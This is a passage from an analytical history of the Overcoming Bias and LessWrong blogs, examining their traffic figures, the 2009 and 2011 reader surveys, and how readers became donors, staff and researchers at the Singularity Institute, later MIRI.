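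Alexander changed his mind on one point after a commenter argued that the inventors of evidence-based medicine, who persuaded doctors to rely on trials rather than their own impressions, had practised x-rationality. He agreed that he had set the standard too high. He now predicted that a course in applied statistics and common biases could improve performance in some fields by 10 to 20%, with most of the gain in the first year. He added that ordinary statistics classes already taught much of this "with a lot less fuss".

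Later that month another user argued that Alexander should have looked for the benefits in groups rather than individuals. Other causes of success may hide an individual's small advantage, the user wrote, but a group can pick the best ideas out of hundreds and promote the people who have them. After a commenter pointed out that the post gave few concrete examples, the user added Google, the investor Warren Buffett and groups of doctors who tracked their results. Google and Buffett had succeeded before Yudkowsky began blogging, so their success is no evidence that his essays helped anyone. LessWrong's users were still debating the benefits in December 2019, when one of them posted an essay called "Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?"

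## How many people read the blogs and who they were

Overcoming Bias and LessWrong each seem to have had a few thousand regular readers by 2009, though nobody counted them. The evidence consists of visits and page views recorded by software on the two sites, different measures quoted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, and two surveys by Scott Alexander, which reached only people who chose to answer. LessWrong's readers were mostly young, male and atheist.

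### Visits, page views and subscribers

In November 2007, Hanson reported in *Overcoming Bias After One Year* that the blog had received half a million "distinct reader visits" and over 12,000 comments, and had published a bit more than two posts a day. That is about 1,370 visits a day and 15 comments per post. He also reported that Technorati, a search engine for blogs, ranked it 7,946th, with 2,281 "blog reactions". Technorati counted links from other blogs, so the rank is evidence that bloggers had noticed the site, but not of how many people read it.

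Yudkowsky's figure sounds much larger. On his website, Yudkowsky wrote that he got "around a quarter-million monthly pageviews" while he was blogging daily, or roughly 8,300 a day. But a visit is one sitting at a site, while a page view is one page loaded. Someone who opens four essays and then closes the browser makes one visit and four page views, so

page views = visits × pages per visit

The two figures would describe equal traffic only if the average visitor opened six pages, which is a lot for a blog. In January 2009, Slee (2009) reported in *One hundred thousand* that his own blog had about 60,000 visits and 100,000 page views, or 1.7 pages per visit. LessWrong averaged 3.6 that March. Yudkowsky's figure works out to 2,300 visits a day at LessWrong's rate and about 5,000 at Slee's. Overcoming Bias had therefore probably grown since its first year, but the increase could have been anything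 from two-thirds to more than threefold.

Different counters could give different page-view totals for the same blog. Slee's 100,000 page views came from Sitemeter, a free counter that bloggers put on their pages, while his blog host, TypePad, counted about 83,000. Overcoming Bias also used Sitemeter and TypePad. Discover's *a year in scienceblogs* put its writer's page views at either 400,000 or 500,000, depending on whether Google Analytics or Sitemeter was right.

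Feed subscribers receive new posts in a separate program, and the site's counter misses any who never load the site. A subscriber count is also the number of accounts at one moment, whereas visits are added up over a year. In *My 2008 traffic stats*, Cutts reported 3.4 million visits, 5.7 million page views and 46,000 feed readers for his blog, and none of these figures can be converted into another. His page views per visit had fallen from 2.1 to 1.7 in a year, so a ratio from one year is an unreliable guide to the next, even for the same blog.

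Hanson acknowledged this gap in *Seven Million Visits*, a later post, writing that many people read Overcoming Bias in ways that Sitemeter didn't record. In *Eight Million Visits* he defended Sitemeter as a consistent measure because it had been on the blog from the start. Both totals include the years after Yudkowsky left, so they don't measure how many people read his essays while he was writing them.

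The records for LessWrong are much better. Google Analytics counted its traffic from 26 February 2009, and Rice published the daily figures in *LessWrong analytics post*. The daily averages below come from those figures and the two statements about Overcoming Bias.

| Site and period | Visits a day | Page views a day |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming Bias, first year | 1,370 | not reported |
| Overcoming Bias, during Yudkowsky's daily posts | not reported | 8,300 |
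| LessWrong, March 2009 | 1,884 | 6,796 |
| LessWrong, April 2009 | 2,327 | 8,816 |
| LessWrong, May 2009 | 1,715 | 5,569 |
| LessWrong, April 2012 | 10,521 | 32,375 |

In April 2009, its second full month, LessWrong had 264,477 page views, about as many as Yudkowsky claimed for Overcoming Bias. This doesn't prove that the whole audience had followed him, because other things could have raised the count. People who argue in comment threads reload pages often, and LessWrong drew more than 12,000 comments in its first weeks, about as many as Overcoming Bias had in its first year. LessWrong may also have lacked a feed at first, since a reader commenting on the 5 March notice, *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong*, asked why there wasn't one. If so, people who would have used a feed had to visit the site, which added to its page views.

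Page views fell by about a third in May, most likely because Yudkowsky had just finished his daily essays. The ban on discussing AI had ended at the same time, but this brought no immediate rush of readers.

Traffic figures for a single day can be misleading. On 16 July 2009 LessWrong had 27,317 visits, more than ten times the usual number, but only 1.3 page views per visit. Most of these visitors must have followed a link from elsewhere, read one page and left. Two days later the site had 2,085 visits, slightly fewer than on the day before traffic started to rise.

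LessWrong averaged 14,900 pageviews a day in August 2010 and more than twice as many in April 2012, the busiest month of its first five years. The site's history page gives the peak as "over 15,000 pageviews a day", which is true but far too low. It may be based on an old figure.

The view counts for individual posts can also mislead. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)*, the summary that accompanied the data, lists "Don't Get Offended" as the most viewed post, with 681,000 page views. Google counted only 128,000 of these as unique, a figure that excludes repeat views within the same visit. The two counts are close for most other posts in the top twenty, so something unusual, perhaps a program reloading the page, inflated this one. Half of the top twenty were pieces Yudkowsky had written for Overcoming Bias, including *An Alien God* with 125,000 views. None of the twenty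 was mainly about AI. Articles by other people on happiness, procrastination and textbooks had more views than any of Yudkowsky's.

A rough estimate of the number of regular readers follows from the visits. If each regular reader makes *v* visits a day on average, then

readers = visits per day / v

If each reader visited once a day, there were about 2,300 readers in April 2009. The number is about 4,700 if they came every other day, and under 1,200 if they came twice a day. These estimates are too high to the extent that they count visitors who had only followed a search result, and too low to the extent that they miss any readers who used a feed. The institute had complained for years that it couldn't find a handful of suitable people, so a few thousand returning readers were a substantial audience to search.

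### How readers arrived

Economics blogs, above all Econlib and Marginal Revolution, were the most visible route to Overcoming Bias. Other people came from Yudkowsky's older circle. According to LessWrong's history page, some LessWrong users had come through SL4, where they would have met his ideas about AI long before his essays on bias. Programmers could also find the blog through Hacker News, a site where they share and discuss links. The *Timeline of the rationality community* links to a November 2008 thread there about "Whither OB?"

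Ordinary readers recommended the blog to friends. In October 2008 nameandnature did so on a personal journal, introducing it as the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, although Yudkowsky was by then writing most of the posts. At least two people in the same circle already knew of it. The blogger admired Yudkowsky's clear writing and "passion for reason", and saw the blog as a gathering place for real-life counterparts of the scholar-monks in Neal Stephenson's novel *Anathem*, but found the series on morality confusing and the essays about Yudkowsky's past mistakes sometimes tedious. nameandnature was undecided about the Singularity and Friendly AI, since the idea seemed far-fetched but that reaction might itself be a bias.

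A friend once told the blogger nameandnature, an admirer of Yudkowsky's essays, that one of the blogger's biases was to find someone very clever and adopt that person's views. Nameandnature thought this bias was common among technical people who had taught themselves some philosophy, and concluded that Yudkowsky's work called for a little care. By this account, the essays could win agreement without giving good reasons for it.

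Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, read Overcoming Bias without adopting Yudkowsky's views on AI. In *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson 2008), he mentioned "two years of reading Overcoming Bias", so he must have started soon after it opened. He was responding to a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the Singularity by about 2045. Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take many centuries or even millennia, mainly because researchers couldn't yet answer much easier questions that had to come first. Experience in his own field had taught him to work on those easier questions. He saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the Singularity, which left everyone else freer to do other things.

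Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating his own ignorance of how to build an AI as knowledge that it was hard and far away. Michael Vassar, soon to be the institute's president, also argued with Aaronson there. They had evidently reached the kind of scientist they wanted as an ally, but two years of essays on clear thinking had not persuaded him.

Some readers became contributors. Robert Zahra made the index of Yudkowsky's posts and published it on a blog alongside notes on willpower and on foods that might reduce appetite. When Yudkowsky listed good early posts in his progress report, he named several contributors, including Alicorn, Kaj Sotala, and MBlume, who had asked about resources for raising young rationalists. The list also included Carl Shulman and Patri Friedman, both among the original authors of Overcoming Bias. One commenter on Less Wrong, however, still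 preferred Overcoming Bias because finding posts of the same quality on the new site meant sifting through many mediocre ones.

### The survey of May 2009

Alexander collected the first systematic evidence about LessWrong's users in May 2009, with a questionnaire that received 166 responses. The site had about 1,700 visits a day that month, so if regular readers visited once a day, about one in ten of them took part.

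Of the 166 respondents, 160 (96.4%) were men, five were women, and one preferred not to answer. The median age was 25 and the mean 27, with a range from 16 to 60. Among the 158 who gave their race, 148 (about 94%) were white, six were Asian, two were Hispanic, one was Black, and one wrote in "Middle Eastern". More than half were single. A woman who read the results had known she was in a minority but hadn't realised how tiny it was. She thought it might help if the women already there wrote more posts.

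Of the 138 people whose politics Alexander could classify, 62 (45%) were libertarians, 53 (38%) were liberals, 17 were socialists and six were conservatives. The share of libertarians was far higher than among the public, as one would expect of a site whose parent blog had spread through free-market economists. Of the 164 who gave a usable answer about religion, 134 (about 82%) called themselves atheists and not spiritual, 14 were agnostic and 11 believed in some kind of supreme being. Of the 106 who named their family's religious background, 92 came from Christian families.

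The average respondent had been in the community for 13.6 months, and so had arrived around April 2008, almost a year before LessWrong opened. Alexander roughly estimated that the average respondent had read about half of Overcoming Bias, including slightly more of Yudkowsky's posts than Hanson's, and spent about half an hour a day on LessWrong. The survey therefore mainly covered people who had followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias to LessWrong.

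On the Singularity question, 85 of the 114 people with an opinion (74.6%) preferred Yudkowsky's version to Hanson's. This does not show a clear win for Yudkowsky in their debate on how suddenly AI would take off, because Alexander asked on the site that Yudkowsky had founded, after Hanson had kept Overcoming Bias for himself. Readers who preferred Hanson had less reason to be there. The other 52 respondents gave no usable opinion, so Yudkowsky's supporters made up only just over half of the total.

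The median guess for the date of the Singularity was 2067. The mean was 9899, because one person had answered 100,000. On average, respondents gave a 73% chance that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe killing more than nine-tenths of it. Ninety-nine were considering cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, but only three had signed up.

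### What the answers can't show

The survey's respondents were volunteers. People who enjoy a site and visit it daily are more likely to see a survey and answer it, so the results probably overstate how committed the average reader was. The survey also could not reach people who had looked at LessWrong, disliked it and left.

The IQ figures are the least reliable. The mean was 146 and the median 141.5. If the usual scale applies, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the median respondent scored higher than 99.7% of the population. But only 68 people reported a score, according to a reader who later analysed the data, and people with high scores are more likely to know and report them. One commenter doubted that any public blog could be that elite, and another compared the answers to bodybuilders' claims about how much they can lift.

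At least one respondent had taken a test with a standard deviation of 24, which makes high scores look more impressive. A score of 146 on that test corresponds on the usual scale to

100 + 15 × (146 − 100) / 24 ≈ 129

The survey mixed such scores together, so it can support the claim that many users did well on tests, but not a comparison with other groups.

Alexander also looked for connections between the answers by, as he put it, "correlating everything with everything else". He reported those that were significant at the 5% level. This means that if two answers had no real connection, a correlation at least as strong would still appear by luck one time in twenty. He estimated that he had tried a couple of hundred pairs, and

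200 × 0.05 = 10

so he could expect about ten "significant" results even if nothing on the questionnaire had any connection with anything else. He warned readers of this himself.

Some of his findings seem to belong to that group. People who thought there were probably aliens in this galaxy were more likely to believe that humans were causing global warming, but people who expected aliens elsewhere in the universe were not. Alexander had no explanation and suspected a coincidence. Other correlations are easier to trust because they were stronger and had an obvious explanation. For instance, people who spent more time on the site had more karma.

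Respondents had guessed the chance that their IQ was above the group's median, and their guesses had a correlation of 0.453 with their reported scores. Alexander wrote that IQ therefore explained 45% of the variation in the guesses, but a commenter pointed out that the correlation has to be squared first, which gives 21%.

### Persuasion or selection

People who had been in the community longer, and had read more of Yudkowsky and Hanson, gave higher probabilities to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics and to the success of cryonics. Alexander noticed that Overcoming Bias had argued especially well for both. Belief in God or in aliens showed no similar pattern. He suggested that newcomers who doubted many-worlds and cryonics might want to read the old posts.

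He was treating the result as a sign that the posts had persuaded people, or at least that they might. But the figures would look the same if they had persuaded nobody. Suppose that 100 people start reading, and that 40 of them already believe in many worlds. If the essays convince 20 of the other 60 and everyone stays, then 60% of the veterans are believers. Now suppose instead that no one changes their mind. Believers enjoy the essays and 36 of the 40 stay, while doubters get tired of them and only 24 of the 60 stay. The share of believers among the veterans is then

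36 / (36 + 24) = 60%

A survey taken once, of the people who remain, can't separate these two cases.

A third possibility is that the early readers were different from the start. A reader who came from SL4 in 2006 may have favoured cryonics for years, while someone who found LessWrong through a friend in 2009 may never have thought about it. Age could also have had an effect, since older respondents were less likely to believe in many worlds. To find out whether the essays changed minds, Alexander would have needed to survey the same people when they arrived and again a year later, including those who had left.

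Some readers changed their views, while others kept reading without being persuaded. One reader later wrote of starting the Sequences as a Christian and finishing them as an atheist, and thought quite a few others had done the same. Aaronson kept reading but stayed unpersuaded, and he was unlikely to appear in a table of LessWrong's users. These individual accounts don't show which outcome was more common.

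The uncertainty affects the recruitment plan. If the essays persuaded people, Yudkowsky was producing rationalists, as he had hoped. But the essays may have mostly attracted people who already thought as he did. The institute could still have found researchers and donors that way, but only among people who already leaned in its direction.

### The survey of 2011

Alexander ran the survey again in 2011 and received 1,090 responses. He calculated most of the 2011 percentages from all respondents, but several of the 2009 percentages leave out people who skipped the question.

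| | 2009 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 1,090 |
| Men | 96.4% | 89% |
| Women | 3% | 8.4% |
| Median age | 25 | 25 |
| Libertarian | 45% | 32.3% |
| Liberal | 38.4% | 34.5% |
| Socialist | 12.3% | 26.6% |
| Atheist and not spiritual | 81.7% | 73.5% |
| Median date for the Singularity | 2067 | 2080 |

The difference in method slightly exaggerates the fall in the share of libertarians. Among people who chose one of the listed political views in 2011, 33% were libertarian, still well below the earlier 45%. Women remained rare, but their share had nearly tripled. A third of respondents worked or studied in computing, and 43% were students. Only 43 people were involved in AI.

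This time Alexander asked how people had found the site:

- 302 had been around since the days of Overcoming Bias, while Yudkowsky was still writing the Sequences.
- 259 had come through other blogs and websites.
- 196 had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky began publishing in February 2010.
- 121 had heard of it from a friend.
- 96 had used a search engine.
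- One person had heard of it in a class.

About half of the 259 named the blog or site. The most common answer was Common Sense Atheism, Luke Muehlhauser's blog, with 18 people, followed by Hacker News with 11. Only six named the economics blog Marginal Revolution. These figures don't show whether economics blogs had mattered earlier, because Alexander did not ask the 302 veterans how they had found Overcoming Bias. Common Sense Atheism's lead fits the 2009 data, in which about a third of those who gave a reason for taking part mentioned atheism. It also fits Yudkowsky's belief that the New Atheists had prepared an audience for him.

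The 302 veterans outnumber everyone who answered the 2009 survey. If their memories were right, that survey missed at least 136 people who were already reading the site and were still there more than two years later. It must have missed even more of the less devoted readers.

Many of the newcomers had read little of the Sequences, the collection LessWrong had grown from. Only 253 respondents had read nearly all of them, while 234 had just glanced at them and 89 had never looked at them.

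The average opinions had barely changed. Respondents gave many worlds a 56.5% chance of being true, compared with 55.7% in 2009, and gave someone frozen today a 21% chance of revival, compared with 22%. Alexander thought this supported treating the results as the prevailing opinion of rationalists, not just the views of one random group. The similar averages show that LessWrong kept attracting survey volunteers with similar views, but people who skipped the surveys could have differed from them in the same way both times.

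When the survey was repeated, veterans were again more likely to believe in many worlds, so that correlation was unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation on cryonics reversed, with veterans now a little less hopeful than newcomers. Alexander said this might be a fluke. A commenter who looked more closely at the answers found that people with strong ties to the community were less likely to put the chance of revival above 50%, but no more likely to put it below 10%. The commenter suggested that they might be less carried away by enthusiasm, or might know more about cryonics. The 36 people who had signed up or were finishing the paperwork gave revival an average chance of 21%, while the 444 who were still considering it gave 27%.

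Both surveys tested how well people judged their own accuracy. In 2009 people guessed when Edison patented the light bulb and stated how sure they were of being within five years. Their average confidence was 27%, and 30% were right. In 2011 the question was when Newton published his *Principia*, and 42% came close enough, against an average confidence of 34%. Most people overestimate their accuracy on questions like these, so the results are mildly encouraging. People did worse at the extremes. Of those who claimed to be 100% certain in 2011, 29% were wrong. One question per survey is also weak evidence, and some people may have looked up the answer.

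Alexander also asked in 2011 which threat to civilisation people feared most. An engineered pandemic came first with 194 votes. Unfriendly AI, Yudkowsky's central worry, came second with 180, or 16.5% of respondents. The ban on the subject had ended more than two years earlier.

### How many more readers were there to find?

In November 2010 a LessWrong user who wanted to "build more rationalists" estimated how many people in the world might read the Sequences if someone showed them the essays. The first estimate was two million. A few days later, in *"Target audience" size for the Less Wrong sequences*, the same user started with the world's population, removed one group after another, and arrived at 17,000.

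| Requirement | People left |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,880,000,000 |
| Speaks English and has internet access | 536,000,000 |
| Atheist or agnostic | 40,000,000 |
| Accepts evolution | 30,400,000 |
| "Intuitive" and "thinking" on the Myers–Briggs personality test | 3,952,000 |
| IQ of at least 130 | 284,544 |
| Has half an hour a day to read | 16,930 |

LessWrong had 6,438 registered accounts and, by one user's count, about 5,500 readers a day, so it might already have reached a large share of its possible audience. The user reported that Vassar similarly thought most people clever enough for the Sequences, and odd enough to read in their spare time, were already there. If so, advertising would achieve little, and the user proposed translating the essays into Chinese or waiting for Yudkowsky's book.

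The count of 5,500 readers was probably too high. Google Analytics recorded about 5,050 visits a day that month, so the 5,500 was very likely a count of visits, in which a person who visited twice in a day was counted twice.

The audience estimate has bigger problems. Each step multiplies the remaining number by a guess, so one bad guess can change the result by a large factor. Without the IQ requirement, which rested on self-reported scores from 2009, the same calculation gives about 235,000 people. The last step excluded everyone with a full-time job, on the grounds that workers have too little leisure on average, although many of them spend half an hour a day online. One critic pointed out that *Predictably Irrational*, a book about bias, was a bestseller and that its buyers can't all have had an IQ of 130. The critic also objected to excluding believers, arguing that people who reason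 badly have the most to gain from lessons in reasoning.

Another commenter tested the conclusion against personal experience. This person knew about a dozen people who met all the requirements. Three of them read LessWrong, each because of a recommendation within the same group of friends. None had found it independently, and several others had tried it on the commenter's advice and not stayed. Suppose that a third of all suitable people already read the site, as 5,500 out of 17,000 would imply. If they were spread evenly, the chance that none of the other nine would already be readers is

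(1 − 0.32)⁹ ≈ 3%

This is decent evidence that LessWrong had not run out of people to reach, although a circle of friends isn't a random sample. It also suggests that recommendations often failed, even with people who seemed like ideal readers.

Commenters suggested reasons the blogs might put off new readers. One calculated that the four core sequences alone ran to between 300,000 and 450,000 words, about as long as *The Lord of the Rings*, so newcomers would be reading several thick volumes of philosophy by an author they didn't know. Another knew several people who would enjoy a blog about rationality if it didn't seem to expect them to accept cryonics, superhuman AI and the rest of transhumanism.

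## Readers who became researchers, staff and donors

In his February 2009 plan, Yudkowsky called for theorists and regular funding. His readers supplied much of the money, and some became staff or advocates. Very few became the kind of theorist the institute wanted.

### Five people who read the blogs

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, is the clearest example of a reader whom the blog persuaded. In 2018 he recalled being convinced by the idea of recursive self-improvement, which he had read about on Overcoming Bias when Yudkowsky was writing there. He mentioned no earlier interest in the dangers of AI. The institute's staff told Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none (Karnofsky 2011). According to Timelines, Tallinn and another donor,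 Edwin Evans, matched gifts to the institute up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11.

Tallinn also persuaded the philosopher Huw Price, who had heard the arguments about AI many times but took them seriously only when they came from someone with a reputation for being practical about software. The two later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

Carl Shulman became interested in AI through the SL4 mailing list, well before the blogs, though they may have kept him involved. He played the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment more than a year before Overcoming Bias opened. In 2009 he presented papers on arms control in an intelligence explosion and on the ethics of superintelligent machines at two academic conferences.

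Brandon Reinhart, who examined the institute's tax forms in *SIAI*, was already worried about threats to human survival and belonged to Alcor, a cryonics organisation. He had pledged to pay for one person to attend the institute's rationality camp, and he decided to give more after reading the forms. To help the institute raise money, he urged other donors to say publicly that they had given, citing Yudkowsky's essay "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate". Yudkowsky had written that essay two years earlier without naming his cause, because of the ban on AI talk. Reinhart didn't say when he had started reading, so he may belong to the later audience.

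Holden Karnofsky read both blogs and, in a 2010 post for GiveWell, expressed respect for their community's critical thinking, but he turned the institute down. When he interviewed its staff in February 2011, he agreed that an unfriendly AI could threaten human survival and that a Friendly one, if it came first, would do an astronomical amount of good. But he doubted that the institute's work would help a Friendly AI come first. He saw few impressive achievements, and suggested that people with rare insight into AI ought to be able to produce a better speech recogniser or translation program along the way. The staff answered that publishing generally useful knowledge about AI might be dangerous.

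Other people had told Karnofsky that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. He called this a Pascal's Mugging and cited Yudkowsky's own essay on the subject. The staff said they agreed with him.

He then discussed the matter with Tallinn at length. A LessWrong post, *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, quotes him as saying that they differed mostly over philosophy, such as how to quantify uncertainty and act on low probabilities, and over how people would use an AI, but little over computer science. So two intelligent readers of the blogs had made opposite decisions because they disagreed about how to reason under uncertainty, the skill the essays were supposed to teach.

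In 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Four years later Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell under his leadership, gave the institute $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research.

Scott Aaronson took the longest to move into AI safety. In 2008, after reading Overcoming Bias for two years, he wrote that human-level AI was probably centuries away. In 2022 he began two years of work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. By then language models could write passable essays and computer programs, and their progress probably influenced him more than anything he had read on the blog.

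Many readers never had to decide whether Yudkowsky was right about AI. In 2008, nameandnature, who was unsure about AI, recommended the essays even to people who thought his ideas about it were silly.

### Money from readers

The best evidence about donors comes from the institute itself, by then called MIRI. For MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 that year how they had first come across the institute. Of about 35 people who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, four named *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and the rest named other sources.

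So about 60% of these larger donors had first met the institute through the blogs. Muehlhauser did not report how much they gave, but it is possible to work out a minimum:

21 × $3,000 = $63,000

In the spring of 2004 the institute's five regular donors together gave $280 a month, or $3,360 a year. Even the minimum is nearly 19 times that yearly total.

The survey has two weaknesses, which work in opposite directions. It counts people rather than dollars, and three gifts dominated the year: $525,000 in a cryptocurrency from the programmer Jed McCaleb, $250,000 from Peter Thiel and $100,000 from Tallinn. All other individuals together gave about $690,000, including matching gifts from their employers. Thiel had supported the institute since before Overcoming Bias opened, so the essays cannot explain his money. The survey also came after some donors who cared mainly about rationality had moved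 their gifts to the Center for Applied Rationality, which had become a separate organisation, so Muehlhauser would probably have found more readers of the essays if he had asked a year or two earlier.

In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous donor says that conversations on LessWrong changed their priorities by convincing them that Friendly AI was a more pressing problem than any of their earlier concerns. Only then did the donor look into the institute, mostly to check a decision already made. MIRI chose the story for publication, so it can't show how common the experience was.

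The institute's total income also grew. The 2008 and 2009 totals below come from Sotala's *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (2011), and the later figures come from the tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

| Year | Total revenue | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $426,000 | not listed |
| 2009 | $628,000 | about $432,000 |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 |
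| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 |

Contributions roughly tripled in four years. The other revenue came mainly from the Singularity Summit and, in 2012 and 2013, from sales of assets.

A few people still supplied much of the money. Thiel gave $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that the institute had raised in the year before Karnofsky's interview, or between 36% and 50%. *SIAI* lists a 2007 gift of $123,000 from Robert F. Zahra Jr, apparently the same Zahra who later indexed Yudkowsky's posts. He gave it within about a year of the blog's opening, so he may have discovered the institute through the blog, or he may have followed Yudkowsky to the blog.

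Amy Willey joined the institute as an intern in September 2009 and discovered two months later that someone was stealing from it. The institute lost $118,803, almost a fifth of that year's revenue. Willey became chief compliance officer in December and chief operating officer the following April.

### Staff, fellows and a shortage of theorists

At the end of 2005 the institute had three full-time people and two researchers. In 2008 and 2009 it still paid salaries to only three people. By February 2011 it had four full-time employees: Yudkowsky on about $80,000 a year, Michael Vassar on $60,000, Willey on $50,000 and Anna Salamon on $36,000. Three others, including the researchers Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, received room, board and $1,500 a month.

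Many newcomers came through the visiting fellowships, which let people live and work with the staff for a few months. Sotala counted 27 fellows by 2011, with connections to universities such as Harvard, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. On a page about its achievements in 2009, which Timelines quotes, the institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said many fellows had first discovered the organisation there. The institute gave no number, and it had an interest in showing that the site worked. Even a few such fellows would have been a quick result, though, because LessWrong was less than a year old.

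The programme, which was meant to find researchers, cost about $15,000 a month, and the staff told Karnofsky that the donations it brought in had almost covered the cost.

Money was no longer the main obstacle by then. Karnofsky asked whether substantially more funding would allow the institute to expand, and the staff replied that they had no immediate plans for it. A project to build a Friendly AI might eventually cost several million dollars a year, they said, but only once they had the right groundwork and team.

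The institute did not have a Friendly AI team. A comment in the LessWrong thread *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* acknowledged that Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of the work on Friendly AI, with Marcello Herreshoff contributing less. It added that the blogs and a planned book had occupied Yudkowsky for several years, partly because he wanted to recruit more people. In 2012, the institute's post *Building toward a Friendly AI team* still described such a team as a goal and left open whether hosting one was the right course.

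In early 2014 MIRI reported that it had three full-time Friendly AI researchers, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Yudkowsky told a conference that year that there were only four in the world, including Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong had argued about AI in the comments on Overcoming Bias in December 2007. When a listener asked about the figure, Muehlhauser said the computer scientist Paul Christiano might count as half a researcher.

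The institute had therefore gone from two researchers to three in a little over eight years. This count is harsh because it includes only people working full-time on the mathematical problems that interested Yudkowsky. It leaves out Shulman and Salamon, who worked on strategy and forecasting. MIRI also wanted to invite back some 25 people from past workshops. But the result was still poor by the standard of the plan, which was to recruit theorists.

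### Other reasons for the growth

Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, wrote in a comment on Sotala's comparison that the institute attracted people through the Sequences, the Harry Potter story, LessWrong, the Singularity Summit and the institute's work with charities that advise people on how to do good. He called the Sequences "the best tool I know for creating rational transhumanists", but he credited the Summit with drawing in David Chalmers, a well-known philosopher of mind who then wrote about the Singularity.

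The Summit ran every year from 2006 to 2012 and brought the institute press coverage and ticket sales. ProPublica lists the institute's programme income for 2011 as $282,134, nearly all of which must have come from the conference. Some supporters bought tickets instead of donating, so the donation figures understate how many people were paying for the institute's work in those years.

Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as head of the institute in early 2009, and Muehlhauser took over less than three years later. Timelines reports that people later credited Muehlhauser with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation among donors. Under him, the institute sold the Summit, changed its name and turned to technical research. About half of the donors who answered his survey mentioned their excitement about that research, so someone who discovered the institute through an essay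 in 2008 might have donated in 2013 because of its turn to technical work.

Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fiction, which he began in February 2010, was a separate work, but it taught many of LessWrong's ideas and sent its readers there. Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford was more independent of LessWrong. It published far more than the Singularity Institute did, and his book *Superintelligence* made concern about the danger of AI respectable to many people after 2014. MIRI's contributions rose from $1.2 million in 2014 to $5.8 million in 2017, long after Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences.

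It is not possible to divide the growth neatly among these causes. Suppose that someone gives $10,000, and would not have done so without first reading the essays, then attending a Summit, and finally hearing about the new research. If any one of the three had been missing, the institute would have lost the whole gift. Each therefore made a difference of $10,000, and adding them up gives

3 × $10,000 = $30,000

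which is three times what the donor paid. A survey question about first contact assigns the whole gift to the essays, while a question about the latest reason for giving might assign it to the research.

Still, the other causes probably could not easily have replaced the essays. MIRI found it very difficult to win donors who had not already spent a long time with ideas such as applied rationality, threats to human survival or effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's time and money. It decided to send new contacts to the communities around those ideas first and ask them for money later. Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion before he started blogging, when he decided that he had to explain the basics first. But these communities may simply attract the few people who would have been willing to give anyway.

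### An early warning

Supporters of the project can point out that it reached its readers early. In 2008 hardly anyone in universities or technology companies worked on the dangers of advanced AI, and someone who wanted to understand the argument had few other places to find it. The essays explained it to a few thousand regular readers, some of whom had money or later held influential positions. Tallinn is the strongest evidence for this view because he named both the argument that persuaded him and where he read it.

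The institute later became a training ground too. Evan Hubinger, who appears on its tax forms for 2020 to 2022 in ProPublica's data, is now a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company. He arrived many years after the Sequences, so his career is better evidence of the institute's influence than of the essays' influence.

The warning sometimes had effects Yudkowsky did not intend. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence, had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, and he was describing Yudkowsky's overall influence, including contacts made through the Summit. But Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. Some people who took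 the danger seriously concluded that they should help build the technology carefully, a course Yudkowsky came to oppose.

### A movement without many theorists

The opposite view is that the essays created a social movement but did little for the theory. Sarah Constantin's picture of the Berkeley community as a haven and the publication record both fit this view. Sotala found 15 papers by the institute from 2008 to 2010, with one citation among them. Over the same period the Future of Humanity Institute, on an only slightly larger budget, highlighted 22 journal articles with 59 citations, 39 of them to a single paper. He thought the Oxford institute's record was much more impressive, but added that the Sequences might matter more than all the papers from both institutes, if anyone could measure it.

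Citations so soon after publication are a weak test, and a theory of Friendly AI might have needed decades anyway. Later events support the criticism better, since the chain Yudkowsky described in 2009, from flyers to theorists to a finished AI, stopped well short of a finished AI. In May 2024 MIRI announced that it would concentrate on convincing the major powers to halt development of the most advanced AI. According to Timelines, its team researching the foundations of the subject left the next month to work independently. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

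Donors had also become less reliable by then. Contributions in 2024 were $595,907, less than in 2010, and MIRI was funding its work mostly from its reserves. But its new aim depends on public opinion, so an audience used to thinking about AI may be more useful than a few more mathematicians, although Yudkowsky did not plan it that way.

### One man's conclusions

A third criticism is that the essays taught Yudkowsky's opinions while appearing to teach people how to think. He explained his methods through examples, and in many of the most memorable ones the right answer was his own opinion on quantum physics, cryonics or AI. Unlike arithmetic students, who can check their answers independently, readers could often check only whether they agreed with him, and might reasonably have taken agreement as a sign of progress.

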